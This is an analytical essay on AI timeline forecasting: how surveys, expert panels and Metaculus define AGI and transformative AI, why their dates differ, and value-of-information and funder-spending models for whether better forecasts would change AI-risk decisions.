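# Whether forecasting when transformative AI will arrive helps in deciding how to reduce AI risk

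## What a timeline forecast is, and when it can be worth having

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects, so test scores do not settle whether a system qualifies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related idea, is defined by ability. It is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though researchers have no agreed test for it. AI risk is the danger that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe through misuse or by slipping out of human control. People who work on this risk have spent years estimating when transformative AI or AGI will arrive, because protective measures may have to be ready first.

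Critics think much of the effort put into timeline forecasts is wasted. Some say the arrival of transformative AI is too poorly defined to have a date, others that nobody can predict the date, and others that knowing it would not change what anyone ought to do. Defenders reply that anyone who picks a quick project over a slow one is already relying on a guess about timing, and may as well make that guess carefully.

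In AI forecasting, a timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over the date at which AI will reach a stated milestone. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought earlier in 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord shows how much a single date leaves out. One of his examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that the milestone would arrive by then. His median, the date with half the probability on either side, was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. His distribution implied a 28 percent chance that the milestone would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later.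 A government that planned only for the most likely term would, by Kokotajlo's own estimate, probably have planned for the wrong one. Ord's own distribution is even broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away.

People often summarize their forecasts as "short timelines" or "long timelines", meaning that they put most of their probability on an early or a late date. These labels are of little use without years attached. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who pointed out that before ChatGPT a short timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years. Many people who expect the same now count as having long timelines.

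### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Published estimates range from next year to the middle of the century. Some combine the views of many people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers given in April and May 2026 by a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records. On Metaculus, a website that combines public predictions, about 1,900 people have forecast when the first general AI system will arrive.

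Several people published new estimates in November 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo talked with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects slower progress. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had just brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to take over AI research within about a year.

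| Source | When | Milestone | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts | Spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | 2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030, range March 2028 to October 2036 |
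| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The milestone in the last row is one way to define the full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of developing better AI systems. It matters so much to the early forecasts because the people who hold them expect progress to speed up sharply after that point. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He changed his mind because of the speed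 of AI's progress in mathematics and reports from inside the AI companies. METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and estimated that progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest single reason they revised their own forecast.

Erdil accepts that AI is advancing fast but doubts the feedback loop, in which better AI systems use a fixed stock of computing power so much more efficiently that years of progress fit into months. In the conversation he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that this happens within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Other well-informed people fall in between, at least for the very near term. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the view of Christiano,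 an AI safety researcher, that if nobody slows down, there is a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government arrives within a year.

The panel's date of 2050 looks late compared with all this, and its forecast is effectively even later, because the date applies only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of that, or 40 percent. The same experts also rated AI's likely effects on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, while their answers on AGI imply only about a 20 percent chance of it by 2039. The comparison is rough, because it sets an average against a median, but it suggests that these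 experts think AI could transform the world before it meets a strict test of general ability. They answered six months before the METR report, and the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed answered in 2023, so neither group's dates reflect the evidence that changed people's minds in November.

### Three objections that critics run together

The oldest objection to all such forecasts is that AGI is too vague a concept. If nobody can tell whether it has arrived, a forecast of its arrival seems to have no subject. Ord agrees that the concept is vague but thinks it can still be useful for planning. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers who see the cloud from the ground can plan to rope themselves together inside it, and so know to pack a rope, even if the haze thickens so slowly on the way up that they could argue for an hour about when they entered it. Ord adds that such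 concepts become less useful close up, and that with AGI "it's already getting a bit misty". In February 2026, for instance, an article in *Nature* argued that existing systems should count as AGI. The objection is therefore stronger now than it was ten years ago.

Forecasters can reduce the ambiguity with an operational definition, one precise enough for observers to agree whether the event has happened. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks about a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Even then, the panelists decide by vote whether such a system exists. Wording can also change the answers greatly. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median went from 2047 to 2116 when the question was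 about the full automation of labor. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked, concludes that people with the same definition, training and data still reach very different dates.

Those who call the date unpredictable have plenty of recent evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters (generalists with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026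 and 97 percent in 2030. The score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. AI researchers made the worst miss. In a late 2024 survey presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, their median answer was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

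Specialists have also had trouble forecasting AI progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of software engineering had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. The group interprets METR's estimate as showing that AI did speed up progress by that much.

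This record is a strong reason not to trust anyone's single-year forecast, but a weaker reason to reject forecasting altogether, because the errors mostly ran in one direction and a reader could have corrected for them. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have had no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A broad distribution can also allow for outcomes that a single date misses. If the milestone arrives in 2027, Kokotajlo's earlier median of 2030 will have been wrong, but his distribution had given some probability to 2027.

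The remaining objection is that even a good forecast of a clearly defined event may leave every plan unchanged. Critics say this about the range that informed people currently dispute, roughly 2027 to 2050, though few would say it about a choice between next year and the next century. Patel's summary of the November conversation gives them some support. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that on either view civilization needs a plan that makes sense. Sarma and colleagues likewise treat a forecast as one input among several, alongside a decision maker's goals, options, constraints and tolerance for risk, so two people who accept the same forecast may rightly act differently.

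The three objections are separate, although critics often present them as one case and an answer to one can look like an answer to all. No exact day marks when a child becomes an adult, but parents can predict it to within a few years and save for it. Nobody can date a volcanic eruption in advance, even though it is a definite event and the town below would benefit greatly from knowing the year. Astronomers can predict solar eclipses to the second, but for most people the knowledge changes nothing. So an argument that AGI is vague does not show that forecasts of it are useless, and a forecaster with a sharp definition and a good record must still show that the forecasts are useful.

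### What a forecast is worth to the person deciding

Decision theory has a measure that brings accuracy and relevance together. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set it out in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best action chosen after seeing a signal, minus the expected payoff of the best action chosen without it. In symbols, with *a* for the action, *s* for the signal and *u* for the payoff:

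value of information = E over *s* [ max over *a* of E(*u* | *a*, *s*) ] − max over *a* of E(*u* | *a*)

The result is also the most money or time that a person should spend on the signal. A signal that would not change the person's choice has a value of zero, however interesting it is.

Suppose someone has time for only one of two projects. The urgent project does most of its good if transformative AI comes early. The slow project needs years to mature and helps only if AI comes late. This example uses invented payoffs and treats early and late arrival as equally likely.

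| | AI comes early | AI comes late | Expected payoff at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent project | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Slow project | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Without a forecast, the urgent project is the better choice, worth 6. With perfect knowledge of the date, the person would choose the urgent project in the early case, for 10, and the slow one in the late case, for 8. The average is 9, so perfect knowledge is worth 3.

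Real forecasts are imperfect. Suppose one is right 60 percent of the time, whether AI comes early or late. If it predicts early arrival, the person carries on with the urgent project. If it predicts late arrival, there is still a 40 percent chance that AI comes early. The urgent project is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 and the slow one 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. The person sticks with the urgent project either way, so the forecast is worth nothing, even though it is better than a coin toss and a careful person would believe it.

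If the forecast is right 80 percent of the time, it can change the person's choice. When it predicts early arrival, they choose the urgent project, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. When it predicts late arrival, they switch to the slow project, which is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, against 3.6 for the urgent one. The two predictions are equally likely, so the average is 7.4, which is 1.4 more than without the forecast. The urgent project is better whenever the chance of early arrival exceeds 37.5 percent, so a forecast of late arrival changes the choice only if it is right more than 62.5 percent of the time.

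That threshold depends on the payoffs. If the slow project were worth 12 in the late case instead of 8, the two projects would tie at 6, and any forecast better than a coin toss would help. The 60 percent forecast, worthless before, would be worth 1. So the complaint that dates "cannot be predicted well enough" is incomplete unless it refers to a particular decision. A poor forecast can help someone who is torn between two plans, but the more clearly someone favors one plan, the more accurate a forecast must be to help, and even a good one may not be enough.

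The defenders are right that everyone who plans relies on a timeline, and the even odds in the example are one. But the value of information is the gain from improving on the beliefs a person already has, and a rough guess may provide most of the benefit. Someone who already gave early arrival a 90 percent chance would gain only 0.6 from perfect knowledge.

Disagreement between experts also matters when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the probability at which the better choice changes. Erdil and Kokotajlo called the difference between them modest, but it would decide this choice. If "early" means that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029, Erdil's estimate of about 20 percent would make the slow project better, by 6.4 to 3.6, while Kokotajlo's estimate of above 50 percent would favor the urgent one.

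A third option, a robust action, might yield 9 whether the milestone comes early or late. It would beat both projects at even odds, and it would beat the slow project even in the late case. Perfect knowledge would change the person's choice only in the early case, raising the result from 9 to 10, so its value would fall from 3 to 0.5. The value of the 80 percent forecast would fall from 1.4 to zero, because the urgent project's expected 8.4 after a signal of early arrival is less than 9. A forecast would have to be right more than 87.5 percent of the time to have any value. This example illustrates the irrelevance objection, which depends on whether such an action exists. If the robust action yielded only 5, it would lose to the urgent project at even odds, and the forecast would keep all its value.

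Vagueness also matters less here, because "early" only has to mean early enough to change the payoffs. For a project to secure AI companies' computers before their AI systems can do all the research, the relevant milestone is the full automation of AI research, and no one has to decide whether those systems count as AGI. Ord similarly chose as his threshold the point at which AI brings dramatic changes to civilization, because plans that mature after it are likely to be disrupted. But a timeline forecast doesn't provide the payoffs. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance, and they argue for conditional forecasts, which estimate how events would unfold under different choices.

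All of this concerns what a forecast is worth to the person deciding, but forecasts can also persuade other people. Forecasters sometimes publish them for that purpose, as with *AI 2027*, the dated scenario by Kokotajlo and others. Lifland and colleagues use their new dates to call for an industry-wide pause in frontier development, followed by an international agreement. Their forecast could be important if it persuaded a government to act, even if it changed nothing they do themselves. A shared forecast can also help people coordinate. For instance, several funders could divide early and late possibilities among themselves instead of all preparing for the same one.

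Leaving aside the effort or expense of getting it, information never has negative value to a lone decision maker, who can always ignore it. But a public forecast can do more harm than good. Ord warns that most people hear a named year as a promise, and that when the year passes without incident, they may dismiss everyone who mentioned it.

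## One survey, two definitions of human-level AI, and dates 69 years apart

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do everything that human workers do. The median answer was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations. Both forecasts are now outdated, since the respondents had seen GPT-4 but nothing later. The gap between them is still worth studying because both came from the same population in the same month, so it gives an idea of how much a timeline can depend on the question rather than on AI.

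### Two questions with almost the same meaning

The team looked for everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and found about 18,500 working email addresses. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15 percent) did. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views on AI risk had little extra reason to respond. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace adds that the team had tested the questions on people who explained aloud what they took each one to mean. Careless drafting is therefore not an obvious explanation for the 69-year gap between the two dates.

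Each question went to a random part of the sample. The tasks question, with 1,714 answers, was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupations question, with 774 answers, was about "full automation of labor", the point when every occupation is automatable, meaning that machines working alone could do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The journal version by Grace and colleagues confirms that both also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

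Every respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the years when the average reached 10 and 50 percent. They had asked the same questions in 2016 and 2022.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
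| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

If the definitions are taken literally, the dates are in the wrong order. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in any job, so full automation of labor should be possible by then at the latest. In all three surveys, the researchers put it more than 60 years later.

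The instruction about feasibility means that the occupations question was not about when businesses would actually replace their workers. The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues describes it that way, saying that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. At one point the report also attaches the wrong definition to the 2047 date: machines that match a typical person in most professions. That definition comes from an older survey that used the same term, and it is a far lower bar than beating people at every task. Casual readers of the survey get confused too, which is unsurprising when a report with a whole chapter on definitions makes these mistakes.

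Sarma and colleagues could still be right about what respondents were thinking. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people considered adoption when answering the occupations question, despite the instruction, or pictured physical work when thinking about jobs but not tasks. The order of the questions may also have mattered. People who got the occupations question first had to say when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Also, only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is correct.

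The 69-year gap probably exists because some respondents were forecasting a different event and others gave a different date for the same one. Other answers in the survey suggest that inconsistent dates for the same event account for a good part of the gap. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people in all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. Adding 30 years to 2047 gives 2077. That sum is crude, because both numbers summarize wide distributions, but it is hard to reconcile with 2116 for AI that is merely good enough to do every job. Respondents also estimated how far their own field had come toward human-level performance since they joined it. At that pace, the median field would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years implied by the tasks question and far from the 93 years implied by the occupations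 question.

The question format also affected the dates. A randomly chosen half of the respondents received fixed probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and supplied the years. The other half received fixed years, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. On the tasks question, the first group gave a 50 percent chance by 2040, 17 years ahead, and the second by 2057, 34 years ahead. The published date of 2047 weights the two formats equally, and the team does not know which is more accurate. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts dates by 10 to 15 years within a single definition, which is less than the 17-year gap here.

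These effects of the question asked are large compared with the differences between groups of researchers. Those who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Years in the field and citation counts made no significant difference.

This difference could have reversed the decision in the two-project example. Suppose "early" means before 2050. The tasks answer puts the chance of early arrival slightly above 50 percent, which favors the urgent project. The occupations answer puts it somewhere between 10 and 50 percent, probably well under the 37.5 percent at which the choice changes, so a reader who relied on it would choose the slow project. If the tasks answer was the right guide, that reader would have chosen a project worth about 4 over one worth about 6, losing a third of the available value.

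In the AI Impacts post, Grace calls the numbers rough estimates that should often prompt closer study of a problem before anyone acts on the exact figures. She argues that they are worth collecting because policy decisions are bets on the future anyway, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. That is a good reason to run the survey, and also to check which question produced a number before repeating it.

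### What newer panels have changed

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tried to avoid this problem by specifying how good the AI must be, at which jobs and at what cost. Its superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 and its experts 2050, both on the condition that most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. These two quite different groups were three years apart on one detailed question, while random samples of a single group had been 69 years apart on two nearly identical questions. The typical expert was still uncertain, with the middle half of their distribution running from 2039 to 2065.

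The panel's question has its own weakness, because it asks panelists to predict a vote. After readers complained, the organizers revised the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which had presented predictions of what the panel would say as predictions of what would happen. The AGI question can be misread in the same way. Someone who was sure that AI would meet the definition in 2035, but expected colleagues to argue about it until 2045, should answer 2045. The panel's date of 2050 may therefore be later than when these experts expect the technology itself.

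Forecasts on Metaculus have the opposite problem. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, using a definition with four conditions. The median has since moved to November 2030. Metaculus has to settle its questions, so it needs conditions that somebody can check. Sarma and colleagues point out that such conditions are narrower than the general idea of AGI and so easier to meet, which probably makes the dates earlier. Some of the 20-year gap between Metaculus and the expert panel comes from disagreement about AI and some from the difference in definitions, but nobody has measured how much comes from each.

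### The case for giving up on AGI as a target

Helen Toner, a policy researcher, thinks the problem goes beyond survey design. Researchers began using the term AGI in the early 2000s to contrast an imagined general system with the narrow systems of the day, each of which could do only one task, such as filtering spam or reading zip codes. A rough idea of AGI was enough for that purpose, and would have remained enough if AI had improved evenly across tasks, because systems would have met every definition at about the same time. But AI's abilities turned out to be very uneven, so a system can meet one definition years before it meets another.

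For example, respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years. AI solved a problem of that class about three years after the survey, while electricians still wire houses. Anyone who had used progress in physical work to judge how close AI was to solving the hardest mathematics problems would have been badly wrong.

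Researchers have tried to build a single scale anyway. Sarma and colleagues describe one by Dan Hendrycks and others, who divided human intelligence into ten areas and adapted psychological tests for each. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, with severe weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. The scale helps show where a system falls short, but it is less useful as a target for forecasts because the total can rise a long way while one crucial ability barely improves.

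Defining the milestone by its effects, as with transformative AI, avoids the need for a scale but is ambiguous in another way. Suppose all AI progress stopped tomorrow and companies then spent 30 years reorganizing the economy around existing systems. Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether transformative AI arrived before the halt or 30 years later. The date depends on laws, investment and habits as well as on AI.

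Toner worries most that people do not notice when they are talking about different things. In her example, one person uses "AGI" for a chatbot with access to tools, another for AI that could run civilization without people, and a third for a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. All three may believe they are discussing the same forecast. The survey provides some evidence for this, since only 10 percent of respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, though the dates they gave varied enormously. She thinks "AGI" stopped being a useful term as early as 2022.

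Instead, she proposes naming the particular change one has in mind and explaining why it matters. She suggests the full automation of AI research, which could cause a sudden acceleration; AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive, irreversible job losses; AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips; and AI that deserves moral consideration. These could arrive decades apart, so a forecast of one may not help someone prepare for another.

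### Why a vague target can still be the right one

Toby Ord accepts most of this. Both he and Toner compare AGI to a cloud, and Toner thinks today's best systems are already inside it. They differ mainly in that Toner would stop using the term, while Ord, in his Forethought essay, keeps a vague threshold but chooses it to suit the decision. His threshold is civilizational change, which AI could bring about by, for example, becoming able to take over if it were misaligned, making half of all people permanently unemployable, or doubling the speed of the world's technological progress.

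Those three examples are also vague, and they could happen years apart. But any of them could disrupt plans that had not yet produced results. People founding a research institute want it to be working before the first one happens, and they do not need to know which one that will be.

A more precise definition would make forecasts easier to check but could make them less helpful. Ord reproduces forecasts from 2023 of when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of current fully remote jobs. Forecasters using that definition have to estimate how hard the last few percent will be to replace, including jobs that people keep for legal reasons or because customers want a human. Little of this affects when safety measures have to be ready. Planners must also estimate how long before or after the forecast date the dangerous period begins.

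We can use the two-project example to calculate this loss. Suppose a forecast of whether AGI will come early or late is right 80 percent of the time, but AGI and the change that matters are both early or both late only 75 percent of the time. Assume also that the two kinds of error are unrelated. The forecast is then right about AGI when the two match with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, and wrong about AGI when they differ, so that the errors cancel, with probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. In total, it is right about the change that matters 65 percent of the time.

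When the forecast is for early arrival, the urgent project is worth 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 2 = 7.2. When it is for late arrival, the slow project is worth 0.65 × 8 = 5.2, slightly more than the urgent project's 4.8. Choosing the better project each time gives an average of 6.2, compared with 6 without a forecast. The forecast is now worth 0.2 instead of 1.4, although the forecaster is as accurate as before. It would be worth nothing if the dates agreed less than about 71 percent of the time.

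| Forecast | Right about what matters | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% accurate about the change that matters | 80% | 1.4 |
| 80% accurate about AGI, dates agree 75% of the time | 65% | 0.2 |
| 100% accurate about AGI, dates agree 75% of the time | 75% | 1.0 |

The bottom row supports Ord. Even if someone defined AGI so sharply that its date could be known for certain, knowing it would be worth less than having an 80 percent accurate forecast of a vaguer event that matters more. The advantage disappears if the vagueness reduces accuracy below 75 percent.

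However, nobody can score a forecast of an event if people will dispute whether it has happened, so nobody can establish that a forecaster is right 80 percent of the time about such events. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The sensible compromise is to use precise questions about nearer events to find out who forecasts well, then ask those people about the vaguer event that the plan depends on. How far skill carries over from one kind of question to the other is unknown.

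Sarma and colleagues also suggest separating three stages so that forecasts better match the decisions they inform. In the first, a system with a given capability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. In the second, people use it in widely available products and ordinary work. In the third, it begins to have measurable effects on things like productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be correct, because they are forecasting different stages.

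The gaps between the stages can be long. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may move faster because companies can distribute software almost instantly. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues also say that very capable AI might speed up its own adoption.

Different decisions depend on different stages. Safety and security measures have to be ready for the first stage, because a dangerous system can do harm before the public has access to it. Retraining programs and changes to schools can wait for signs of the third, which leaves more time to watch and adjust. If the 2023 survey's 2116 date partly reflects respondents who were thinking about adoption, it might be useful to a labor ministry, but someone securing an AI company's computers should ignore it.

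The stages do not solve the problem of uneven abilities, because each ability has its own first stage. Sarma and colleagues note that AI may become dangerous in hacking or biology before it counts as AGI by any definition. A plan for those dangers needs a forecast of those abilities, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive is at best a rough substitute.

### When some people say it has already happened

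Arguments about definitions used to concern a distant event, but some respectable academics now say that AGI is here. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, and they conclude that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

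They argue that we should judge machines on the same kind of evidence we accept for people. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they set out three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They found that leading language models had already reached the lower two. They did not require the highest, because hardly any human reaches it and we still call people intelligent.

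The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's date of 2050 is compatible with this position, despite appearing to contradict it. The panel's definition requires a system to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. No person could do that, so a system could be as intelligent as any person by Chen and colleagues' standard and still be decades away from meeting the panel's.

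Anyone who accepts the *Nature* definition has nothing left to forecast, because by that definition AGI has already arrived. The world did not change dramatically when it did, so the arrival of AGI in this sense was a poor guide to the timing of the changes that matter. Someone who had planned to finish a project before then would have rushed for no good reason.

For people who use a stricter definition, a forecast still means what it did before February, as long as the definition is stated with it. Without the definition, the forecast is now nearly meaningless. Someone who has read that AGI already arrived, and then hears that it has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030, cannot tell whether the forecaster is unaware of that claim or is using a different definition. The dispute also has practical consequences where money or duties depend on the word, as they did in a contract between OpenAI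 and Microsoft.

Most decisions about AI risk do not require settling whether AGI has arrived. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, disagreed in November about how much AI would speed up AI research. Neither of their probabilities would change if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived in February.

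## A funder deciding how fast to spend its money

A foundation that works on AI risk has to decide how much of its capital to spend each year. It can spend money now to buy protection in time for an early AGI, or invest the money so that it can buy more if AGI comes late. But any money still unspent when AGI arrives will have protected nobody. At a return of 8.5 percent a year, $100 million becomes about $150 million after five years and $400 million after 17. Waiting therefore looks much better to a foundation that expects to have 17 years than to one that expects to have five.

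Tristan Cook's *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022) compared roughly those two possibilities and estimated how much a funder would gain by planning for the right one.

### How the model works

The estimate extends a model from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), published two months earlier. In this model, a single funder controls all the money meant for AI risk and spends it on research and influence. Research covers the knowledge and skilled people that could make AGI safe. Influence is the ability to get AI developers to use that work, through personal connections or laws.

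Three equations describe how the funder's capital (*M*), research (*R*) and influence (*I*) change over time, where *x* is yearly spending on research and *y* is yearly spending on influence. With the default values, they are:

*M*′ = *rM* − *x* − *y*

*R*′ = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

*I*′ = *c* · *y*^0.2 · *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

Capital earns a return *r*, which starts at 20 percent a year and falls toward 8.5 percent. Returns to spending diminish quickly because the exponents on *x* and *y* are small. Doubling a year's spending produces only 23 percent more research or 15 percent more influence, which is a reason to spread the money over many years instead of spending it all at the end. The last terms are losses. Research goes out of date slowly, but half of any influence disappears in about three years, for instance because the companies where the funder has contacts fall behind their rivals. The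 factor *c* shrinks over time because influence gets more expensive as more groups compete for it.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and each can only partly replace the other. The chance that AGI goes well, *Q*, rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation does the most good in the middle of the range. Cook's medium-difficulty setting gave a 10 percent chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The funder's timeline supplies *p*(*t*), the probability density for AGI arriving at time *t*. The quantity to maximize is

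*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) · *Q*(*t*) · e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

*U* is the chance of success averaged over the possible arrival dates, discounted by 2 percent a year for the risk that some other catastrophe makes the work useless. A program searches for the spending path that maximizes *U*.

Cook then considered two timelines. The short one had a median of 2027. The medium one was the Metaculus forecast at the time and had a median of 2039. A funder unsure which is right assigns each a probability, averages the two distributions using those probabilities as weights, and follows the best spending path for the combined distribution.

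| Credence in the short timeline | 25% chance of AGI by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

Much of this doesn't show up in the median. If a funder goes from being certain of the short timeline to thinking the two timelines are equally likely, its median date moves by only three years, but the date by which it expects transformative AI with 75 percent probability moves by 11.

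Cook also ran a version that tracks a community's capacity instead of its capital. Capacity includes skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. The community can let it grow or use it up through "crunching", Cook's term for work that helps immediately, such as adding safety features to current systems or asking policymakers for favors. Capacity grows faster than money, at first by 40 percent a year, while the products of crunching lose most of their value within two years.

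### What a mistaken timeline costs

Suppose a funder has been following the best path for one timeline and becomes convinced of the other. Cook compared the old path with the new one, judging both by the funder's new beliefs. The results for medium difficulty were:

| Version | Timeline the funder now believes | *U* on the old path | *U* on the new path | Gain from switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
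| Capital | Short (2027) | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Capital | Medium (2039) | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | Short (2027) | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | Medium (2039) | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

The summary at the top of Cook's post gives a 40 percent gain for moving from medium to short timelines and 20 percent for the reverse, but it evidently has the two directions swapped. In both versions, the figures show a larger gain for the funder who was sure of 2027 and switches to 2039. Cook also concludes in the discussion that the people with the most to gain are those who are highly confident in short timelines but mistaken.

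Wrongly expecting AGI in 2027 is the worse mistake because the funder spends heavily at once, gives up years of investment returns and then loses much of the influence it bought. A funder that wrongly expects 2039 spends too little, but even the best plan for a late date includes a good deal of early spending. Wrongly expecting 2027 harms a community more than a funder because the capacity a community uses up early would have grown faster than money.

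A better timeline forecast also helps the funder most when AGI is hard to make safe. If it is easy, the funder does well on almost any spending schedule, so a better forecast adds little.

Cook found that a funder gains little or nothing from adjusting its spending when its credence about timelines shifts by less than 10 percentage points, and very little even when it moves from 40 to 60 percent. A funder can adjust its spending gradually, and near the best path a slightly wrong rate does almost no harm. Most arguments about timelines move people by around 10 points. If the loss grows with the square of the error, as it usually does close to an optimum, responding to a shift of that size is worth about a hundredth as much as responding to a complete reversal, a gain of less than half a percent.

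### From the cost of a mistake to the value of a forecast

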